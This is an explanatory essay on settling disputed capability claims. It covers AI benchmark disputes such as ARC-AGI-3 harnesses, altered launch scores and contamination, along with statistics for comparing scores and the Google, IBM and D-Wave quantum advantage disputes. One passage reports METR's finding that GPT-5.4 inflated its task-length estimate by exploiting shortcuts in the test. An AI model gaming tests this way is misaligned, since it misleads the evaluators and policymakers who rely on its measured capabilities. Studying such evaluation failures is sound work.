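# How disputed capability claims between rival technology developers are settled, and who could verify frontier AI claims for policymakers

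## What is a disputed capability claim, and what would settle it?

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a stated task at a stated level under stated conditions. Developers of new technology usually make such claims by comparing their system with a rival's, and the rival often objects. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, while Claude Opus 5, a model from its competitor Anthropic, had scored 30.2%. OpenAI changed two software settings, ran its model again and announced a score of 38.3%.

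ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, replied that its official scores use one standard set-up for every model to keep comparisons fair. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet then accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI had also changed the games. Its own account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), gives 38.3% as the score on the public games, where the official set-up produced 13.3%, not 7.8%. About five points of the apparent gain therefore came from the choice of games.

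### The parts of a claim

To check a claim like this, an outsider needs to know the task, the measured performance, the rival system or method used for comparison, the conditions, and what evidence the claimant has made available to others.

Slogans tend not to name a task on which they could be tested. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its new model, Astra, as the "world's most intelligent and aligned model". The comparison table in the same post, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on two broad tests, by 61.2 to 65.7 on one and 57.2% to 65.0% on the other. Nobody can say whether these results refute the slogan, because "most intelligent" does not name anything to measure. A benchmark specifies what to measure through a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. DeepSWE, for example, consists of 113 software engineering tasks, each with its own program that checks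 whether the model's code works.

Interpreting a score also requires knowing the scoring rule. A score of 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 compares the model's play with a human baseline for the number of actions, and is not the share of games won. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The comparator is often the weakest part of a capability claim, because developers frequently copy a rival's score instead of running the rival's system. Google DeepMind states in its evaluation note for *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that results for other companies' models come from those companies' own reports unless otherwise noted. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared four launch tables from one week and found that the same model could have very different scores in them. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5, while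 Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Copying a published score is reasonable when the test conditions match, but when they differ, the table misleadingly looks like the result of a head-to-head experiment.

Conditions include how many tries a system gets. When the developer xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it reported a score of 93.3 on a mathematics exam. Data Phoenix recounts in *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* that xAI got this score by letting the system try each problem 64 times and taking the most common response as its answer. With one try per problem, Grok 3 scored 77.3, below the 86.6 of OpenAI's o3-mini.

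Conditions also include the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts with which testers run a model. The July dispute was mostly about the harness. ARC Prize's version discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every step. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize ran it both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. With reasoning effort switched off, the model still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings.

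Outsiders may get very little evidence for a claim. OpenAI tested Astra internally and reported a hallucination rate (how often it makes things up). Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, looked for the method and found that OpenAI had not published even the number of test items.

### Four disputes that look like one

A dispute over a capability claim may be about whether the result happened, whether the comparison was fair, what the result means, or who deserves the credit. Each question needs different evidence, so a company accused of making an unfair comparison does not answer the objection by insisting that its score is real.

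It is sometimes unclear whether a reported result happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that figures in the launch post had moved in Astra's favor. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that archived copies of the post showed five altered scores. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI explained that most evaluations carry a few points of noise. An engineer at another company told Fortune that late changes are routine and suggested that developers say what they changed. Neither remark establishes which figures are correct. One discrepancy is simple to explain, since Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores of 98.6% in a press draft and about 99.9% in the published post both appear in ARC Prize's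 table, at different levels of reasoning effort.

In 2019, IBM disputed the fairness of Google's quantum computing comparison. It questioned Google's estimate of how long a conventional supercomputer would need, not whether Google's chip had run. The most widely repeated comparison for Astra, 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar defect, because the higher score came from OpenAI's harness and the lower one from the standard harness. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison, later put the like-for-like figures at 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. It is odd that OpenAI explained in July why 7.8% understated its old model and then used 7.8% as the baseline for its new one, although a footnote disclosed the harness used for Astra.

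Both sides can accept every test result and still disagree about what the results mean. OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to say that Astra qualifies. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Rerunning the test could not resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what its results show about AGI.

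Who deserves credit for a result is a separate question. Opus 5, the model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia, and it is unclear whether the achievement is Anthropic's or Nvidia's. OpenAI also announced in its launch post that Astra "helped establish" that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the bound of 240 that the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reached. A reader can accept the proof and still not know how much the model contributed to it.

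### Ways of checking

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At first, the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

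Replication is narrower. It means that people other than the claimant obtain the claimed result again under the same conditions, which are hard to reproduce. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and announced a score of 75.4% for Opus 5. The benchmark's creators reran Claude models with the official settings on the tasks that need no internet access, and Opus 5 scored 70.2%. The lower score does not show that Anthropic misreported anything, because the rerun measured something slightly different.

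A model can also score well because its training data contained the test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. The usual protection is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep from developers so that no system can have trained on them. ARC Prize, for example, publishes 25 demonstration games and scores models on others. Newly written items serve much the same purpose. On ExploitBench, where models turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version from ones dating from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of that drop may reflect harder material rather than lost memory, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. Still, 39.0% is the better starting point for estimating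 how Astra would handle new vulnerabilities.

Adjudication is any process that ends a dispute with a result most informed parties accept. ARC Prize's decision to publish scores from both harnesses, each labeled, is a modest example. It resolved the dispute over the score but not the argument about AGI.

### When is a lead a lead?

Suppose a lab reports that its system solved 62% of 500 tasks, and that a rival's system solved 58% of the same 500. The tasks stand in for a much larger set that the testers could have used, and a different 500 would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. The standard error of a score is roughly how far it tends to stray from the score on that larger set. For tasks that a system either solves or fails, it is

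$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks. This gives 2.17 percentage points for the lab's system and 2.21 for the rival's. If the samples are independent, as they would be if each company had drawn its own 500 tasks, the squares of the errors add:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{2.17^2 + 2.21^2} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

The 4-point gap is then about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large about one time in five. Researchers conventionally look for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance produces one time in twenty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats a gap of one standard error as very weak evidence.

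But the two systems took the same tasks, and that makes a sharper test possible. A task that both solved, or both failed, does not help to rank them. Only the tasks on which they split do. If the lab's system alone solved *b* tasks and the rival's alone solved *c*, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The totals of 62% and 58% require only that *b* exceed *c* by 20. They are compatible with all of these cases:

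| Solved only by the lab's system | Solved only by the rival's | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 110 | 3.1 points | 1.3 |
| 70 | 50 | 2.2 points | 1.8 |
| 50 | 30 | 1.8 points | 2.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 |

The top row assumes that one system's success on a task is unrelated to the other's. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so the true position is probably lower in the table. A reader who has only the two headline percentages therefore cannot tell whether the lead is probably real or could easily be luck. Publishing the results for each task would settle this and take almost no effort.

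Adding tasks also helps. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times in five, but one input looks wrong. On the stated assumptions, a variance given as 1/9 should be 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. The calculation also leaves out the randomness in a model's answers. When that is included, the same method implies that a 500-task test with one attempt per task will reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Ten attempts per task would lower that to between 4 and 5 points. If tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the true error is larger. Miller found it was three times larger on one reading test.

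In OpenAI's table of DeepSWE results, Astra scores 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Opus 5 73.7%. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so the standard error of each score is about 4 points. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark's own leaderboard runs every task four times, which might reduce the error to about 3 points. Either way, the order of those three models carries almost no information. Some benchmark builders now routinely report errors. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skill in language education, for example, follows Miller's method over 1,000 tasks with three runs each.

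This arithmetic does not detect unfair comparisons. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points because of the harness, so playing a thousand more games would not remove the difference.

### How disputes end

A claim may survive a challenge. ARC Prize in effect upheld OpenAI's complaint that the official harness held its models back, since it now also reports results with the developer's settings. More often, a claim survives in a narrower form. For example, a figure of 13 hours was reduced to 6, and a 99.9% result is now labeled with the harness used to produce it.

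Some claims are overturned. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores that came from an internal build rather than the released model, and Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, later said Meta had fudged the results. Other disputes stop mattering before anyone settles them, because a newer model overtakes the ones in question. In a field that moves this fast, that may be the most common ending. Five weeks after OpenAI and ARC Prize argued over whether GPT-5.6 Sol deserved 7.8% or 38.3%, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, and it hardly mattered any longer which of the July models had been ahead.

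### What governments need to know

A government cannot always wait for that. If it restricts chip exports to keep a foreign competitor behind, it needs to estimate how far behind the competitor is. Launch tables are a poor basis for that estimate when a model's score can differ by 23 points depending on who reports it. Release decisions also depend on capability findings. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, and launched the model with stronger safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reported that the same capability had already delayed the release. Officials who plan the defense of hospitals or power grids have to decide whether to prepare for the level of capability suggested by a score of 100% on old vulnerabilities or by a score of 39% on new ones.

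The right test depends on the decision it will inform. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes a controlled comparison, which uses the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system, from an attempt to draw out the strongest performance a capable user could get. An agency choosing between two suppliers mainly needs the controlled comparison. A security planner needs the strongest performance, because an attacker will not use the standard test setup and a fair comparison can dangerously underestimate what the attacker could do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget it tried.

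Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. It accepts that companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, and proposes that independent experts with access to non-public information audit developers' safety and security claims. Policymakers would then rely on the auditor's word instead of the developer's, so they would need reason to think the auditor is competent and independent.

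## How was Google's 2019 quantum claim tested by its rivals?

In October 2019 Google announced that its quantum processor, Sycamore, had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. If true, this was a quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum computer had done a task faster, more cheaply or more accurately than any known classical method (one that runs on ordinary computers). Most people then called this quantum supremacy. A draft of Google's paper had leaked in September, and two days before the official announcement Fortune (2019) reported a reply from IBM, which builds both quantum computers and supercomputers. IBM estimated that the calculation would take two and a half days by classical methods.

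Only Google had Sycamore, but anyone with enough ordinary computers could attempt the same task, so rivals could test the 10,000-year estimate without Google's permission or help.

### What Sycamore computed

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, gives a 0 or a 1 when measured. Until then, its state is a weighted combination of both. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2^*n* numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of *n* zeros and ones. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of measuring its string. Google used 53 qubits, which have about nine quadrillion amplitudes.

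The task was random circuit sampling. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) had proposed it three years earlier, on the grounds that a classical computer would have to simulate the whole circuit, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. It works like this:

1. A program draws up a random sequence of elementary operations, called gates. Google's hardest circuits had 20 cycles, each with a layer of gates on single qubits and a layer on neighboring pairs.
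2. The chip runs this circuit and measures every qubit, which gives one string of 53 digits.
3. The chip repeats the same circuit about a million times. Some strings are much likelier than others, in a pattern that depends on the whole circuit.
4. A classical computer works out how likely a faultless machine would have been to produce each string that the chip actually produced.

The score, called linear cross-entropy, compares those probabilities with pure chance:

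$$F = 2^n \times \overline{p(s)} - 1$$

The barred term is the average ideal probability of the observed strings. For a machine that outputs strings at random, this average is 1/2^*n* and the score is 0. A faultless machine outputs the likely strings more often, and for random circuits of this depth its average is 2/2^*n*, which gives a score of 1. A machine that runs without error a fraction *f* of the time and otherwise outputs random strings scores *f*, so the score estimates the chip's fidelity, roughly the share of runs without errors.

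Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) gives a fidelity of 0.00224 for 53 qubits and 20 cycles, with an uncertainty of 0.00021. This means about one run in 450 was error-free and the rest produced noise. Though low, the fidelity is clearly different from zero. A million strings from one circuit would not have been enough to show this, because the standard error would have been 0.001, nearly half the fidelity, so Google averaged over ten circuits to reduce it.

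Step 4 was a problem because it requires the exact simulation that is supposed to be infeasible. Google estimated that scoring the hardest circuits would have taken around five million years, so it scored simplified versions that left out some of the gates between the two halves of the chip. On easier circuits, where it could score both the simplified and complete versions, the results were similar, and Google inferred that the same held for the hard ones.

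*Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling*, a later Google paper, cites another team that computed the score for the 2019 experiment and confirmed Google's prediction. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) recounts that a group at the University of Science and Technology of China also repeated the experiment in 2021 on its own processor, Zuchongzhi. As that title suggests, some critics were still not satisfied. IBM was not among them, and called the experiment an excellent demonstration of progress in hardware.

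### Where the 10,000 years came from

Google compared its quantum processor with Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and ran easier versions of the task there. With 12 cycles, nearly the whole machine took 1.29 hours to produce a million strings at 0.5% fidelity. For 14 cycles, Google ran a small part of the job and extrapolated that all of it would take 68 days. From 16 cycles on, its program needed more memory than Summit's individual nodes had.

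For 20 cycles Google switched to a program that cuts the chip into two halves and simulates each separately. Every gate that crosses the cut multiplies the number of cases to add up, usually by four, and 35 gates crossed it. Because Sycamore was so noisy, a fair imitation needs only 0.2% of the cases. Google timed 1,000 pieces of this job on its cloud service, at an average of 246 seconds each, and scaled up:

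$$4^{30} \text{ pieces} \times 246 \text{ s} \times 0.002 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ core-hours}$$

The calculation would take about 18,000 years on a million processor cores, so the published figure of 10,000 years was a round number. Running it in the cloud would cost $3.1 trillion. Google's supplement describes the estimates as a lower bound, although it also mentions an unused shortcut that might cut the time by a factor of 16.

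None of this was secret or careless, but the announcement presented one program's estimated running time as a fact about supercomputers. Martinis and Boixo (2019), in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, wrote that they had "determined" that the world's fastest supercomputer would take 10,000 years. Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on the team, was more careful in Signal Integrity Journal. Foxen expected better hardware and algorithms to reduce the estimate, but was reassured by the margin, which was then a factor of 1.5 billion.

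### IBM's two and a half days

IBM's objection was that Google had forgotten about the disks. The most direct way to simulate a quantum circuit is to store every amplitude and update them all gate by gate. At 8 bytes per amplitude, the storage needed for 53 qubits is

$$2^{53} \times 8 \text{ bytes} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{16} \text{ bytes} = 72 \text{ petabytes}$$

The amplitudes would not fit in Summit's working memory, which totaled about 2.4 petabytes across 4,608 nodes of 512 gigabytes each, but they would fit on its disks, which held about 280 petabytes. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping the amplitudes on disk, loading them into memory a slice at a time, applying as many gates as possible to each slice, and writing it back. They estimated that the whole job would take 2.55 days, with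 almost three quarters of that spent reading and writing the disks and only 6.5% on arithmetic.

Longer circuits increase the estimated run time far more for Google's method than for IBM's. Google's estimate rises from two weeks at 14 cycles to 175 years at 18 and 10,000 years at 20. IBM's rises from 1.61 days at 14 cycles to 2.55 at 20, and reaches only 6.45 days at 36. IBM's method would also produce all the amplitudes almost exactly, a much better result than a million noisy strings.

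Still, IBM's number was an estimate too. Pednault and colleagues write that they "did not carry out these computations"; they combined published speeds from other machines with internal IBM tests. A Chinese team working on its own simulation later described IBM's reply as being at the stage of "ideas rather than results" in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021). Even if IBM's estimate was right, Sycamore was still about 1,100 times faster than Summit. IBM argued that this was not quantum supremacy, because the term originally meant doing what classical computers cannot do, and a classical computer could finish this job in two and a half days.

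Disk storage also runs out quickly, because each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. IBM estimated that simulating 54 qubits would take 5.80 days and about half of Summit's disk space. In *Quantum supremacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that 55 qubits would already be too many for Summit's disks, and that 60 would require 33 Summits. Aaronson thought these growth rates mattered more than the exact time for 53 qubits. That is a reasonable view of where the technology was heading, but it does not support Google's 10,000-year estimate.

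### Classical computers catch up

Over the next five years the classical time for Google's task kept falling. Sycamore's own time was 200 seconds for a million strings.

| Date | Classical machine | Time | Fidelity | Run in full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | One million processor cores | 10,000 years | 0.2% | No |
| October 2019 | Summit, using its disks | 2.55 days | Nearly perfect | No |
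| May 2020 | Cluster comparable to Summit | Under 20 days | 0.2% | No |
| November 2021 | 512 graphics processors | 15 hours | 0.37% | Yes |
| April 2023 | Frontier supercomputer | 6 seconds | 0.2% | No |
| June 2024 | 1,432 graphics processors | 86 seconds, for three million strings | 0.018% (score 0.2%) | Yes |

Most of this progress came from tensor networks. A tensor network represents each gate as a small table of numbers and links two tables wherever a qubit passes from one gate to the next. The computer then merges the tables until it has the amplitudes needed. It never has to store all nine quadrillion of them, and a good order of merging can enormously reduce the computation required. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba took this approach in *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020). They timed pieces of the job on real machines but did not run all of it.

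*Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (2021) describes a simulation run in March 2021, in which 60 graphics processors computed exact probabilities for two million strings in five days. A million strings chosen from these scored 0.739 on Google's test, more than 300 times Sycamore's score. But the simulation did not perform the same task as Sycamore, because its strings shared many of their digits and so were correlated, whereas Sycamore's came from independent runs.

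Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) closed that gap eight months later in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*. They cut four two-qubit gates out of the network, which broke eight links. Each broken link reduces the computation needed but halves the fidelity, so breaking eight lowered it to 1/256, and a further approximation lowered it to an estimated 0.0037. That would be a very poor simulation of a perfect quantum computer, but it is better than Sycamore's 0.0022, because noise had made Sycamore much easier to imitate. The team produced about a million uncorrelated strings in 15 hours and published them with its code. As far as the team knew, nobody had done the full task on a classical computer before.

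The 10,000-year estimate was therefore far too high. Sycamore was still faster, since 15 hours is 270 times as long as 200 seconds. Pan and colleagues expected that one of the largest supercomputers could do the job in a few dozen seconds, but they had not tried it.

In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 1,432 graphics processors to produce three million strings in 86.4 seconds, compared with Sycamore's 600. They call this the first unambiguous experimental refutation of Google's claim, which slightly overstates the result. They generated 1,024 candidates for every string they needed, roughly estimated the candidates' probabilities, and kept the three million likeliest overall. Choosing likely strings multiplies the score by the natural logarithm of 1,024, about 6.9, without making the simulation more faithful. They measured its fidelity at 0.018%, less than a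 tenth of Sycamore's. By their own formula, this should give a score of about 0.13%, not the 0.2% they report.

Zhao and colleagues therefore did the task faster than Sycamore if it is defined as producing independent strings with a score of 0.2%, but not if it is defined as sampling from the circuit's output with a fidelity of 0.2%. They also say that they used less energy than Sycamore, but their figures are 13.7 kilowatt-hours for the simulation and 4.3 for the chip's cooling.

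By then Google had more or less conceded the point. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) estimates that Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, could do the 2019 task in 6 seconds. Frontier is only about ten times faster than Summit, so nearly all of the improvement came from better methods.

### Larger circuits, harder to check

Google responded by making the task harder. In a 2023 paper, it reported an experiment with 67 qubits and 32 cycles, at an estimated fidelity of 0.1%. This time Google published several estimates of how long the Frontier supercomputer would take to produce a million strings, under different assumptions about its memory and storage. If each processor works within its own memory, the job takes 10 trillion years. If the machine can pool all its working memory, the job takes 10,000 years. If it can also use all its disks, and moving the data takes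 no time, the job takes 12 years. This last case is a version of IBM's 2019 objection, and its estimate is shorter than the first by a factor of nearly a trillion.

In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a 105-qubit chip, and again offered a single comparison, saying the chip took under five minutes to do a computation that would take a leading supercomputer 10^25 years. Like the 2019 figure, the 10^25 years is an estimate based on the classical methods Google considered.

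Larger circuits are harder to verify. Nobody could compute the score of the 67-qubit experiment, because exact simulation is even harder than imitating a noisy chip. Google instead estimated the fidelity by cutting the circuit into patches small enough to simulate, scoring each one and multiplying the results. It also ran circuits forwards and then backwards to see how often the qubits returned to their starting state. Both checks agreed with Google's model of the chip's errors.

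These checks matter because a noisy enough chip can get a misleading score. When errors are frequent, the two halves of the chip behave almost independently, and a classical program can score above zero by simulating them separately. One such program took 0.6 seconds on the 2019 task, though it scored only about a tenth of what Sycamore did. Google calculated how many errors per cycle a chip can make before this becomes a risk, and found the 67-qubit experiment well below the limit. This is decent evidence, but it comes from the company making the claim. In 2019 the hardest circuits were just small enough that outsiders could eventually check the score directly. They can't do this for circuits that are safely beyond classical simulation, so some researchers now design circuits with built-in checks.

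### IBM's turn

In June 2023 IBM published an experiment in *Nature* that used its 127-qubit Eagle processor. IBM claimed "utility" rather than supremacy, meaning that the chip could give reliable answers to a physics problem too large for exact brute-force simulation. The problem was a kicked Ising model, which represents a grid of tiny magnets subjected to regular pulses. The answers were averages, such as how strongly the grid is magnetized, rather than individual strings. IBM corrected for noise by running the circuits at several noise levels and extrapolating to zero. On the hardest circuits, the approximate classical methods IBM had chosen for comparison stopped giving reliable answers.

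Within weeks, Begušić and Chan (2023), in *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing*, used a different classical method to reproduce the results on a single laptop core, in less time than the quantum experiment had taken. Their program tracked the quantity being measured backwards through the circuit and dropped the terms that contributed least. Another group reproduced the results using a tensor network with the same layout as the chip, and *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) lists further replies.

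IBM's 2019 disk method could not have handled 127 qubits, because storing 2^127 amplitudes is impossible. But the number of qubits was a poor guide to difficulty, because an average over a fairly regular system can be much easier to compute than samples from a random circuit. Although the classical results undercut the comparison, they agreed well with IBM's corrected data, which gave IBM independent evidence that its chip and noise correction worked.

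Researchers have since used IBM's machines to make the kind of claim that IBM criticized in 2019. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) appeared in September. A month earlier, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) examined the classical simulation of a different IBM sampling experiment.

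### Why the comparison stays open

Google's claim had two parts that need different kinds of evidence. The first was that Sycamore had produced particular strings with a particular fidelity, which enough checking can establish because it concerns something that happened. The second was that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same task. That covers every program anyone might write, including those nobody has thought of yet, so one fast enough program would refute it, but no number of failed attempts to write one can prove it.

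Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, does not settle how long a classical computer would need to match Google's chip. Google used it in its supplement to argue that a classical program can save time in proportion to the chip's noise, but no more. This leaves open how long the full, noise-free simulation takes. As Pan and colleagues observed, the 10,000-year estimate rested on a particular algorithm, not on a bound that applies to all algorithms. Even a proof that classical computing time must grow exponentially with circuit size would not establish how many seconds a 53-qubit circuit takes.

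Aaronson expected something like this in 2019, when he compared quantum supremacy to eradicating measles rather than landing on the moon. A quantum lead can disappear when someone finds a better algorithm, just as measles can return to a country that has eliminated it. Researchers now keep a public register of advantage claims, where rivals can post their attempts.

A claim is much safer when it gives a date and names what it is compared with. Google could have made a less exciting announcement, that Sycamore had done a task nobody had yet done on a classical computer and that the best program Google had tried would take 10,000 years. The second part is still true, and Pan and colleagues' evidence suggests that the first stayed true for two years.

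## Does it help to publish the problem and invite rivals to attack it?

Google's critics needed two years to do the full task behind its 2019 quantum advantage claim on a classical computer. When D-Wave, a Canadian quantum computing company, announced a quantum advantage in March 2025, two groups released classical replies within the month. D-Wave had made this easier by posting a preprint a year earlier, and one of the groups could run its own program on the same 20 random test problems and compare errors directly. But in the summer of 2026, the two sides still disagreed about who had won.

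### D-Wave's million years

D-Wave announced in a press release, *Beyond Classical*, that its Advantage2 machine had simulated a magnetic material in minutes. The company claimed that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years and more electricity than the world uses in a year to do the same. The research paper appeared in *Science* the same month.

The material is a spin glass, a disordered magnet. Each qubit stands for a tiny magnet that points up or down. Couplings of random strength push some pairs to align and others to oppose each other, and no arrangement satisfies them all. D-Wave's machine is a quantum annealer, which does not run circuits of gates as Sycamore does. It works like this:

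1. A strong field puts every qubit into an equal mixture of up and down.
2. Over 7 to 40 nanoseconds, the machine weakens the field and strengthens the couplings.
3. The machine reads out every qubit, which gives one string of ups and downs.
4. After many repetitions, an ordinary computer works out how strongly each pair of qubits tends to agree. This number is the pair's correlation.

For small systems, D-Wave calculated the correct correlations on supercomputers and measured the annealer's error against them:

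$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}}(c-\tilde{c})^2}{\sum_{\text{pairs}}\tilde{c}^2}}$$

Here *c* is the annealer's correlation for a pair of qubits and *c̃* is the correct one. Nobody has the correct values for large systems, so D-Wave checked that order in the glass grew with system size and running time at the rate that theory predicts. That is weaker evidence, since a machine could get the overall rate right and some individual correlations wrong.

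The preprint *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024) tested three families of classical methods. Two did badly on longer runs of a flat, 64-qubit lattice. According to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026), D-Wave then dropped both and used only the third for its other lattices. The preprint estimated a classical running time of "millions of years", later revised to nearly one million. Like Google's 10,000 years, this estimate was extrapolated for one method.

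### Tensor networks and belief propagation

That method was a kind of tensor network. The simulations of Sycamore used tensor networks to represent a circuit, but a tensor network can also store the state of many qubits, with one small table of numbers per qubit and links between the tables. In the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions*, Joseph Tindall, a physicist at the Flatiron Institute in New York, compares this to a zip file. The size of the links, called the bond dimension (χ), limits how much entanglement the network can store.

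D-Wave's method arranges the tables in a single chain, which suits a line of qubits. A chain that winds through a three-dimensional block separates many neighbors, and its links must be large enough to make up for that. For *N* qubits in three dimensions, the cost grows roughly as

$$\text{time} \propto N\chi^3, \qquad \ln\chi \propto N^{2/3}$$

so it soon becomes hopeless.

Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, linked the tables in the same pattern as the lattice. This pattern needs much smaller links, but the lattice contains loops, and extracting exact answers from a network with loops is generally infeasible. To avoid this problem, they used belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. For each link, the program computes a short summary of what the tables on one side imply for the other. It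 builds each summary from those on neighboring links and repeats this until the summaries stop changing.

Belief propagation is exact for a network that branches like a tree. In a lattice, the same information can travel around a loop and get counted twice. Tindall and colleagues accepted this error while moving the state forward in time, then used more careful methods to read out the correlations. On three-dimensional lattices, they added corrections for the short loops. For a given simulated time and accuracy setting, the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of qubits. Tindall did many of the first calculations on a laptop.

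### What each side simulated

The Flatiron team's errors were lower than the annealer's on diamond lattices and on square lattices rolled into a cylinder, and about the same on cubic lattices. The second reply that March, *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025), came from EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Mauron and Carleo represented the qubits' state with a formula with adjustable parameters, and used random sampling to estimate how those parameters should change over time. They simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 qubits in a few days on at most four graphics processors, with an estimated error below 7%.

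D-Wave's team responded in April with a comment on the Flatiron preprint (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2025), which praised the Flatiron and EPFL simulations and listed what they had left out. Flatiron had not attempted bicliques, in which every qubit in one group connects to every qubit in another. Its three-dimensional systems had at most 54 qubits. It had calculated correlations between pairs of qubits, but not the four-way correlations that D-Wave used to check its largest systems. It had also used only couplings that can take many values between −1 and 1, although D-Wave had run harder problems in which every coupling is exactly −1 or 1. EPFL had covered only the sparsest lattice and the shortest running time.

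The Flatiron paper appeared in *Science* in May 2026 with large diamond lattices added, and the Simons Foundation announced that the paper had overturned D-Wave's claim. Five days later, D-Wave (2026) said its result stood because the new version still lacked some of the experiment's lattices, sizes, couplings and measured quantities. Two later simulations addressed some of these gaps. The table shows the progress made on simulating each part of the experiment by September 2026.

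| Part of the experiment | D-Wave's annealer | Classical simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 324 qubits | 324 qubits (Tindall and colleagues) |
| Diamond lattice | 567 qubits | 900 qubits (Tindall and colleagues) |
| Cubic lattice of paired qubits | 432 qubits, later 3,367 | 54 qubits (Tindall and colleagues) |
| Biclique | 96 qubits | 72 qubits (Wiersema); 256 in a simplified version (Sels) |
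| Couplings of exactly −1 or 1 | Yes | Large errors in D-Wave's tests of Flatiron's method |
| Four-way correlations | Yes | Simplified bicliques only (Sels) |
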